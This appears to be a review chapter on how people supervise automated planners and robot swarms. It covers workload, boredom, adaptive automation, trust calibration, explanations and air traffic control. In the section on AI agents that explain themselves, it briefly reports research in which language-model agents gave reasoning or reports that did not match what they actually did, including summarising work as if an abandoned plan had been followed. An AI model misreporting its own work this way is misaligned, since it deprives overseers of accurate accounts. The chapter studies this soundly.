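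In the standard single-server queueing model, the average time from request to answer is 2.5 times the working time at 60% utilisation, 3.3 times at 70% and 5 times at 80%. Delays grow faster as utilisation rises, but there is no threshold at 70% either. The right limit depends on how much delay the mission can tolerate.

It also depends on how much watching the job needs. In the example based on Senders's rule, five displays took up half of the operator's time, so the operator would begin to neglect them once other tasks took more than 50%. A rough warning level of 70% seems reasonable for deciding how many staff to employ, but an operator at 65% is not necessarily safe.

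### Why performance can fall at both ends

When workload is too high, requests wait longer and operators skip checks, forget what they were about to do or approve plans they have not examined. When it is too low, their attention wanders, and if something goes wrong, they have to work out what has been happening before they can act. Psychologists often draw the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with performance best at moderate workload.

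Some of the evidence on low workload comes from air traffic control. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite a study in which poor planning judgements caused a larger share of controllers' errors when traffic was light. This doesn't show that controllers made more errors overall, because the share would also rise if other errors became rarer. In another study they cite, controllers who reported high boredom reacted more slowly and performed worse than those who reported little. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also mention Northwest flight 188, whose crew flew 150 miles past Minneapolis in 2009.

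A quiet job can still be tiring, since staying alert for rare events takes effort. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes a disagreement about why attention declines in such jobs. Hancock blames features of typical laboratory displays that bore people and make them feel they have no control. Real workplaces may not share these features. Warm and his colleagues argue that automation turns operators into monitors, which makes the decline more likely however good the display is. If Hancock is right, a better interface could solve much of the problem.

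The upside-down U is a useful summary, but it can explain almost any result after the fact. If performance falls when operators get more work, researchers can say the operators were past the peak, and if it rises, that they had not yet reached it. The curve is testable only if researchers say in advance where the peak is.

### Letting operators set the rate of prompts

When OPS-USERS prompted operators at fixed intervals to consider new schedules, they had a higher workload if the prompts were more frequent. Clare and colleagues then tested 29 people who had used the system before, giving them a dial to set the interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each person performed three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions (62%).

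| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Average interval during the mission | Median interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

On average, excluding missions in which they switched the prompts off, operators slowed the fast prompts down and sped the slow ones up, but stayed fairly close to the initial speed. Staying close looks like the anchoring that led the designers of the adjustable goals to avoid sliding scales.

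Neither utilisation nor operators' self-rated workload differed significantly between the three starting rates. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let operators moderate their workload. That is plausible, but more than a third never touched the dial when prompts started at 30-second intervals. Some may have learned from practice how to handle frequent prompts.

Performance depended on the starting rate. Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked targets for the least time, when the prompts initially came every 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when the prompts initially came every 45 seconds. This is puzzling because the starting rate made no significant difference to how busy operators were or how often, on average, they opened the schedule tool. Perhaps a prompt breaks an operator's concentration even when they ignore it. The missions also used different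 scenarios, which the researchers considered similar in difficulty. If each scenario was always paired with the same starting rate, a slightly harder scenario could have produced the same result.

In either case, the 70% limit would not have predicted the drop, because operators who started with the fast prompts were no busier than the rest. The experiment also shows why designers should choose the starting value carefully, even if operators can change it.

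### Four quiet hours

Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested what happens when operators have very little to do. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. At the slowest rate, it needed input about eight times in the session.

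On average, participants focused on the simulation 34% of the time, were distracted from it about 44% of the time, and divided their attention for the rest, for example by eating while they watched. They became less able to stay focused as the hours passed, although their reaction times to events generally decreased.

The best performer was distracted for about 10% of the time. The second-best was distracted far more but scored only 1% lower, because he switched regularly between the simulation and other things and looked back often enough to help the automation when necessary. Mastracchio and colleagues report that he was distracted for almost a third of the session, while Mkrtchyan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, report about 45%. The higher figure fits better with the original study's finding that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

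The experiment does not establish MIT News's report that operators "performed better, with a little distraction". Nobody assigned participants to be distracted, and those who paid more attention generally performed better. The second-best performer shows that a person can sometimes look away for long periods without much harm, at least in a simulation where a late response has mild consequences.

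Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to teach others his habit of switching attention back and forth. In one of each student's two sessions, a chime like a doorbell sounded in their headphones to prompt them to switch, more often at some times than at others. Students could bring books and laptops, and only six targets appeared in four hours. The chimes made no significant difference to workload, attention or performance. Some students were already watching, so the chimes confused them.

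These students were distracted only 12% of the time, so most of them didn't need the chimes. The researchers suggest that the chimes helped the most distracted student, who scored above average in the session with chimes and below average in the one without. However, his score was lower with the chimes, which came in his first session, when he had less practice. He moved up relative to the others partly because they also did worse.

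### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise a very large group of robots comes from a DARPA field exercise held in November 2021 at a US Army training site at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied two commanders in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). The commanders usually took turns deploying a swarm of drones and ground robots. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

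The commander wore a virtual reality headset and sent the robots into a mock town to find hidden targets and disable threats. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that the commander could launch in stages. The commander could also issue "tactics", such as surveying a building, and either choose the robots for the task or let the software choose them. The robots planned their own routes and tried to get around obstacles without help.

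The researchers estimated workload with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, along with a microphone and a noise meter. Neural networks estimated mental, physical, speech and listening workload separately from these signals. The researchers added a value for visual workload and combined all five into one score, usually every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload, based on earlier laboratory work.

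Scores reached the overload threshold in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The overload added up to about 31 minutes out of 17 hours, spread over eight of the 12 shifts. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. There was no underload.

A third of the overload came on 16 November, when important visitors watched the first 35 minutes. The commander normally waits for blocked robots to free themselves, but this time began issuing tactics early to get the swarm moving. Scores reached the threshold in 16% of the estimates during the visit and about 5% afterwards. Workload also peaked when the commander was trying to work out which robots were stuck and which had been put out of action.

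The longest overload came the next day, when hardly any real robots were flying. The communications network kept failing, gusts reached 28 miles an hour, and the commander was trying to issue tactics through a system that the team had to restart with 30 simulated vehicles. About half an hour later, more than 100 simulated vehicles were operating and the commander's workload generally stayed in the normal range. Workload therefore depended much more on whether the automation was working than on the number of robots.

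In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explains that a commander's workload rose while they prepared a tactic and fell sharply once they issued it. Launching a finished plan hardly affected workload, since the commander only had to press a button. Much of the planning work had moved to before the mission, as it had for the teams in the disaster exercises.

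The 3.1% figure is less certain than it looks. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload from a model of a different task. That average stayed the same whether a commander was searching a crowded scene or had nothing to see, so the estimates may have missed both overload and underload. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings.

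Stress, by contrast, raised the estimates. At times they showed physical overload in a commander who was not moving nearly enough to cause it. The estimated workload averaged about 47 on the 100-point scale, whereas the commanders' own ratings averaged 33. The two scales may not be equivalent, so the gap does not show which was more accurate.

Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!", which seems fair for these two people. But both had helped develop the system and used its interface three to eight hours a week. Their colleagues changed batteries, watched for safety problems and relayed messages. The trial shows that one expert with a support team can command such a swarm. A delivery company that wants to give each new employee 100 drones would need evidence from ordinary operators.

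### When the swarm changes size

Robots break down or join a mission late, so the size of a swarm can change while someone is supervising it. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies, with 34 participants, of how this affects people. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a screen. In every clip one drone vanished, and they had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

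In the first study, swarms ranged from 4 to 20 drones and changed by at most two drones between clips. After a small decrease, people tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the swarm had stayed that size. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. Hunt and colleagues suggest that workload lingers after a decrease and that gradual increases help people adjust. Small changes had little effect on accuracy.

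A simpler possible explanation is that participants repeated their previous rating because this was easier than judging afresh. Someone who had just rated 14 drones as a 5 might give 12 drones a 5 as well. That would produce both patterns even if no workload carried over. But some participants did describe lingering effects, and one said that the changes were "throwing me off".

The second study changed the number of drones by 4 to 16. When the change was eight or more, the pattern in the workload ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger changes would move the ratings further from normal. They interpret the disappearance as a mental "reset" that supports their prediction, but the ratings showed the opposite of what they had predicted, and only the accuracy results fit.

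They recommend adding robots gradually and, where possible, removing them in larger groups. This is worth trying, but spotting missing drones in short clips is only a small part of a supervisor's job. The trial at Fort Campbell suggests that losing ten robots to crashes will affect a commander very differently from having ten leave because they have finished their work.

### Automation that adapts to the operator

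Software that can estimate an operator's workload during a mission can also respond to it. In adaptive automation, the software changes how much of the work it does, usually taking on more when the operator is overloaded and less when the operator is bored. In adjustable automation, the operator makes that choice. The prompt-rate dial differed slightly from both because it changed how often the software prompted the operator for a decision, but not how much the vehicles could do alone.

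The main argument for letting the software choose is that a busy operator may not have time to delegate. Cummings and Thornburg report little evidence that operators hand tasks over to automation when their workload is high. Delegating adds work, because the operator has to decide what to hand over and check that the automation has interpreted the request correctly.

Adams and colleagues describe a laboratory system that used the same kind of workload estimates to choose how much to automate and how to interact with the operator. It improved overall performance when operators supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Oregon State University hopes that similar sensors will eventually help robots adapt to firefighters and other emergency workers. But the researchers designed the laboratory task to produce known levels of workload, whereas the commanders at Fort Campbell also had to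 cope with visitors, wind and broken equipment.

False alarms would be common in a job like theirs. Suppose an operator is overloaded 3% of the time, and the software correctly detects 80% of overloaded moments but also mistakes 5% of normal moments for overload. It would then detect overload correctly 2.4% of the time (0.03 × 0.80) and wrongly 4.85% of the time (0.97 × 0.05). About two-thirds of its detections would be wrong, so the software would often take work away from an operator who was coping well.

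Even a correct change can cause trouble if the operator does not notice it. Cummings and Thornburg describe mode confusion, in which an operator tries to take control without understanding the automation's current goal. Adaptive automation adds to this risk because the operator has to keep track of the software's current role as well as the vehicles. The longest overload at Fort Campbell came from trying to get the existing automation to work, so more automation would have done little to help the commander.

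The danger depends on what the software changes. Suppose a drone planner normally waits for approval, but when it detects that the operator is overloaded, it dispatches drones unless the operator objects. If the operator is busy with calls about the concert, the planner might start sending drones over the crowd just when the operator is least likely to stop it. It would be safer for the planner to postpone schedule changes that offer only a small saving. If it had misjudged the operator's workload, a few drones would fly slightly longer routes for a minute or two, and every new plan would still need the operator's approval.

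## Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the automation, and reliance is acting on what it does or proposes. An operator short of time may approve a plan without checking it, whether or not they trust the planner. A change to a planner's display can raise operators' trust without helping them use the planner better.

### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. A dispatcher would not need to trust a drone route planner if they could check every route in a second, or if they would lose nothing from a bad route.

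Reliability is how often the automation is right, regardless of what people think of it. In Lee and See's account, people's beliefs about the automation shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes their intention to use it. Other factors, such as time and workload, also affect whether they use it. An operator who trusts a planner may not have time to set it up, and an overloaded operator may rely on one they distrust.

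Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

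Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people treat the automation's recommendation as correct and ignore, or never look for, evidence against it. It is closely related to complacency.

Experiments on automated advice often count every acceptance of wrong advice as misuse and every rejection of correct advice as disuse. This is easy to measure but rather harsh, because a person who cannot spot a planner's mistakes and sensibly follows it is counted as misusing it every time it is wrong.

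### Alarms that sound and alarms that stay silent

An alarm calls for two kinds of trust, because the operator has to decide what to do both when it sounds and when it is silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which means acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which in this narrower sense means acting as if all is well when it is silent.

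In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed faults should reduce only reliance on silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge showed a fault in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 faults but sounded falsely 32 times, and a fourth had one that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

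Students whose alarm missed some faults watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the faults it missed. False alarms damaged both kinds of trust. Students who got them could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent, because the alarm never missed a fault. But even then they tracked the target worse than the group with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. They were also worse at telling faults from normal readings than the students whose alarm missed faults.

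These alarms were wrong in 40% of trials, far more often than most operators would tolerate. But false alarms can outnumber real ones when faults are rare, as in the example of software that detects operator overload. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of the disuse of automation to designers who overlook this.

### When to override a planner

Suppose that each of 100 deliveries has two possible routes, one right and one wrong. The planner picks the right route 90 times, and an operator working alone would pick it 80 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cases divide as follows:

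| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planner right | 72 | 18 |
| Planner wrong | 8 | 2 |

An operator who always defers to the planner gets 90 deliveries right. The two disagree in 26 cases, and the planner is right in 18 of them, so an operator who overrides it every time they disagree gets only 80 right. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would give 85 on average.

To do better than 90, the operator has to be selective. If they override the planner in c of the 8 cases where they are right and it is wrong, and in w of the 18 cases where the reverse is true, the number of correct deliveries is

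90 + c − w

Suppose a planner gets 90 cases right on its own. An operator who makes six good overrides and three bad ones raises the total to 93, but with six good and nine bad, the total falls to 87. This operator could reach at most 98, by making eight good overrides and no bad ones. Overriding therefore helps only if the operator can tell which cases the planner gets wrong.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. If a planner is right 90% of the time, an operator who expects that accuracy is calibrated on average, but that belief alone gives them no reason to override the planner in any particular case.

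Operators also need what Lee and See call resolution, meaning that their trust rises and falls with the automation's capability. Suppose the planner gets 490 of 500 deliveries right on ordinary days but only 50 of 100 on days with a concert or a street market, so it is right 90% of the time overall. An operator who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of day should defer to the planner on ordinary days and use their own judgement on the others. This raises the total to 490 + 80 = 570 out of 600, or 95%, because the operator knows when the planner is weak, even though they are no better at choosing routes than before.

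### How trust changes

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tracked how much 75 people trusted an automated aid that helped them recognise images they had seen earlier. Over 40 trials, the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Their adjustments also showed outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and a contrast effect (judging an event by comparison with the one before).

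It can be rational to react more strongly to failure than to success, because people who expect automation to work most of the time learn more from a failure. Suppose an operator thinks a new planner is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95% of the time, or mediocre, meaning right 75% of the time. After one success, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to about 56%. After one failure, it drops from 50% to about 17%.

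Early impressions also tend to last. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, cites research in which people revised their expectations of a multi-purpose AI system only cautiously from one task to the next. Their first few tasks therefore disproportionately influenced what they later delegated.

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tried to predict trust from moment to moment. They had 51 people supervise a simulated ring of robots that searched for 30 survivors. Operators used a slider to widen the ring, which covered ground faster, or narrow it, which detected survivors more reliably. They reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and prompted them for a report.

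In simplified form, the model is

next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate since the mission began, so it is negative during a bad spell. A sets how much of the current trust carries over, B sets how strongly trust responds to performance, and G is a constant term. The model is "switched" because it has one set of these numbers for good spells and another for bad ones, so it can describe a person who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly, which would not be possible with a single set. Other settings keep trust between 0 and 100%.

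Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their values of A. They called 59% ambivalent, 33% pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to gain it) and 8% optimistic (the reverse). These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 of 49 people, so the grouping seems to leave out two participants. The ambivalent group's trust carried over about equally in good and bad spells, but responded to performance nearly three times as strongly in bad ones. Bad spells therefore affected many people outside the pessimistic group more than good spells did.

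The fitted values also show where the model fails. For the pessimistic group, A is 0.988 and G is 0.932 in a bad spell, compared with 0.997 and 0.275 in a good one. If trust is 90% and performance is close to zero, trust falls by about 0.15 points per step in a bad spell and barely changes in a good one, which fits the group's label. But if trust is 50%, the model implausibly predicts that it rises in both cases, and faster in the bad spell. Perhaps few people in this group ever reported trust that low, so there was little data to fit the model in that range.

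The researchers hope that automation will eventually use such a model to estimate a supervisor's trust and guide it towards an appropriate level. To do this, the software would also have to determine how much trust it deserves in the current situation. For example, a planner that has failed to account for a concert would have no evidence that the operator trusts it too much.

### Influencing trust before the mission

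Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tried to set operators' trust before they worked with a planner. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, gives the full results. Forty-eight people from MIT trained on OPS-USERS, then split into three equal groups. One group read six favourable comments from earlier users, one read six unfavourable ones, and one read nothing. Each person then supervised two 20-minute missions. *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (The Psychologist, 2015) quotes one of the unfavourable comments: "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler."

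The researchers expected scepticism to help because the planner was known to be imperfect. A person who accepted all its schedules searched 56.2% of the area. The 48 participants averaged 63.0% and exceeded that person's figure in 80 of their 96 missions. Unlike the nine collaborators in the earlier OPS-USERS experiment, these participants were not chosen for their performance, so the result is better evidence of what a typical operator adds.

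Favourable comments raised trust before the missions, when people who had read them gave ratings about 14% higher than those who had read nothing. Unfavourable comments made no significant difference compared with reading nothing, although The Psychologist reports that they lowered trust. By the end of the experiment, trust no longer differed significantly among the three groups.

The comments did not significantly change how much area operators searched, but the group that read unfavourable comments attacked a target by mistake, or against orders, in 11 of its 32 missions, compared with 3 of 64 for the other two groups combined. Clare thinks these operators may have had less attention to spare and missed an instruction, because they answered two of the messages sent during the mission more slowly than the group that read favourable comments.

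The effect on search appeared only among the 18 people who played video games at least weekly. These gamers tended to trust the planner more than other participants did. Gamers who had read unfavourable comments asked for new schedules more often, created more search tasks and searched 66.0% of the area, compared with 59.6% for those who had read favourable ones. People who rarely played games behaved much the same whatever they had read.

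The 2015 paper describes this as a 10% improvement from lowering gamers' trust to a more appropriate level, but the evidence is weak. The two groups had five and six gamers, and Clare analysed gamers separately only after seeing the results. The difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086), even though the test counted each person's two missions as separate results. Neither group differed significantly from gamers who had read nothing, so the favourable comments may have worsened performance rather than the unfavourable ones improving it.

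Clare also found that operators in the missions with the best coverage had fairly low trust throughout, while in the missions with the worst coverage trust started higher and fell. The successful operators may have recognised the planner's weaknesses sooner, but operators whose missions were going badly also had more reason to lose trust.

General praise or criticism of a planner does not help an operator decide which plans to question. In the delivery example, a more sceptical operator would probably make more overrides, both good and bad. It would be more useful to tell operators that the planner looks only a few waypoints ahead and may neglect the far side of the map, because they could then watch for that mistake.

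### Does it help to see the planner's reasons?

One participant in Clare's experiment lost trust "every time I saw a path on the screen that I was not expecting". An unexpected path may be a mistake, or it may be better than the one the operator expected. If the planner displayed the reasons for each path, the operator might be able to tell which.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, it also showed how it had made its calculations and which conditions, such as terrain or traffic, they included. With this information, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the program more.

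For about half of the students, the program also showed a confidence rating of "somewhat" or "highly" confident with each recommendation. The ratings made no overall difference. When the rating was lower, students rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the correct ones, so the ratings changed how willing they were to agree without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

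Explaining advice can also make people more inclined to agree with it, whether or not it is correct. In two earlier experiments by Tatasciore's group, people who saw the reasons for the advice became more accurate, mainly because they accepted more correct advice, but they also became more inclined to agree in general. In another study that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, people with more information rejected less of the wrong advice and got worse at distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

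In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of information and recommendations separately. They gave 142 students a similar task, varied the amount of information about the program's calculations, and showed a recommendation in only half of the missions. Extra information raised trust, but significantly improved the students' choices only when a recommendation came with it. Recommendations helped the students choose the right vehicle, but also made them worse at noticing when the program's information was wrong. Gegoff and colleagues think the students examined the information less closely when the program had already suggested an answer.

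Everything relevant was on the screen in these experiments, so a careful student could find the program's mistakes by checking its calculations. But an operator who coaches a planner often knows something that the calculations leave out. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) comes closer to this case, because its participants had information about personality fit that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions when they couldn't see its reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief account of it, and 81.7% when they saw a long one.

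This agreement is reliance, though the paper calls it trust. An increase of four percentage points is small, and agreeing with the AI was not always a mistake. Still, the reasoning could not address the missing information, so it gave people no good reason to set their own knowledge aside. In the concert example, a clear, correct explanation of why the route over the park avoids housing might still persuade an operator to ignore the crowd.

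### AI agents that explain themselves

Language models can explain almost any answer fluently, including a wrong one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into a model's reasoning and asked people to find them. People were worse at finding them when their trust and agreement were higher. This is a correlation, and the causation may run in either direction, since someone who has noticed an error has less reason to trust the answer.

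The same difficulty affects *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which tested Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Users could read a record of the agent's steps, but it was long and slow to check, and they missed small errors that had important effects. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was correct, by 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large difference. Some difference is unavoidable, because people who have found an error know that the agent was wrong. Still, the result confirms that a confident user may have missed something, as did the programmers who overlooked silent faults in their agents' code.

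Researchers can avoid mistaking confidence for accuracy by measuring both. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed each participant eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and paid 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Participants also rated how much they trusted the AI. Someone who believed every answer would report high trust but judge only half of the answers correctly. An explanation that raised trust ratings but not the number of correct judgements would make people more confident without making them better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

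An agent's explanation may also be untrue. In the vehicle experiments, the display showed the numbers the program had used. A language model writes its explanation as separate text, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. The risk is greater on a long task, where an agent may write a plan, depart from it and then summarise the work as if it had followed the plan. A log kept by separate software is better evidence of what the agent did, although it does not show why.

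Even a true explanation may not address what the user needs to decide. *Assistant or Actor?* points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to decide whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the result is correct. An agent might accurately explain why the figures in an email are right when the user never wanted the email sent.

### What air traffic controllers trust

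The experiments so far treat trust as a relationship between one person and one machine. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) examines it in a working team. The researchers observed controllers in two British operations rooms and interviewed them about the observations. Each controller handles the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, and passes them on to the controller of the next. Controllers work in regular teams called watches, partly to learn each other's ways of working.

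An air traffic controller who knows a colleague well may leave some coordination unspoken and use shortcuts that move aircraft through faster and save fuel. With an unfamiliar or newly qualified colleague, the controller works more formally and states intentions more fully. The controller can still rely on this colleague to a degree, trusting the institution that trained and tested them. Controllers also have to qualify separately for each sector they work in. Throughout a shift, they track how busy their colleagues are and adjust their own work.

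Controllers treat their software with similar care. One of their tools predicts conflicts between aircraft from the instructions they have issued. They learn from experience and from each other which unusual cases it may get wrong, and when in doubt they compare it with other tools. They are trained never to base a decision on tools alone. Their knowledge of when the tool may be wrong is much like the resolution that Lee and See describe, except that the whole watch helps to build it.

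Procter and Rouncefield consider using an AI agent either to recommend actions to a controller or to control a sector while a controller supervises and steps in when necessary. They conclude that controllers will need to see enough of the agent's behaviour to judge whether its actions are appropriate, and that training should cover its methods and limits. They did not observe anyone working with such an agent, so these conclusions are reasonable inferences from how controllers treat colleagues and existing tools.

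Their account suggests further problems for software that takes over a sector. Controllers of neighbouring sectors would have to trust it too, although they would not supervise it. At first, they would probably treat it like an unfamiliar colleague and stop using the shortcuts they use with people they know, so aircraft might take longer to cross its boundaries even if it controlled its own sector perfectly. They would also need a way to see when it was struggling. An update could suddenly change its behaviour, and controllers on the watch might then wrongly rely on their experience of the old version. The institution would have to decide how to test the software for each sector, and when an update is large enough to require a new test.

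Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to take over from an agent. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. If hours spent watching an agent counted towards the 14, controllers could stay qualified while losing those skills. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating people between supervising and hands-on control.
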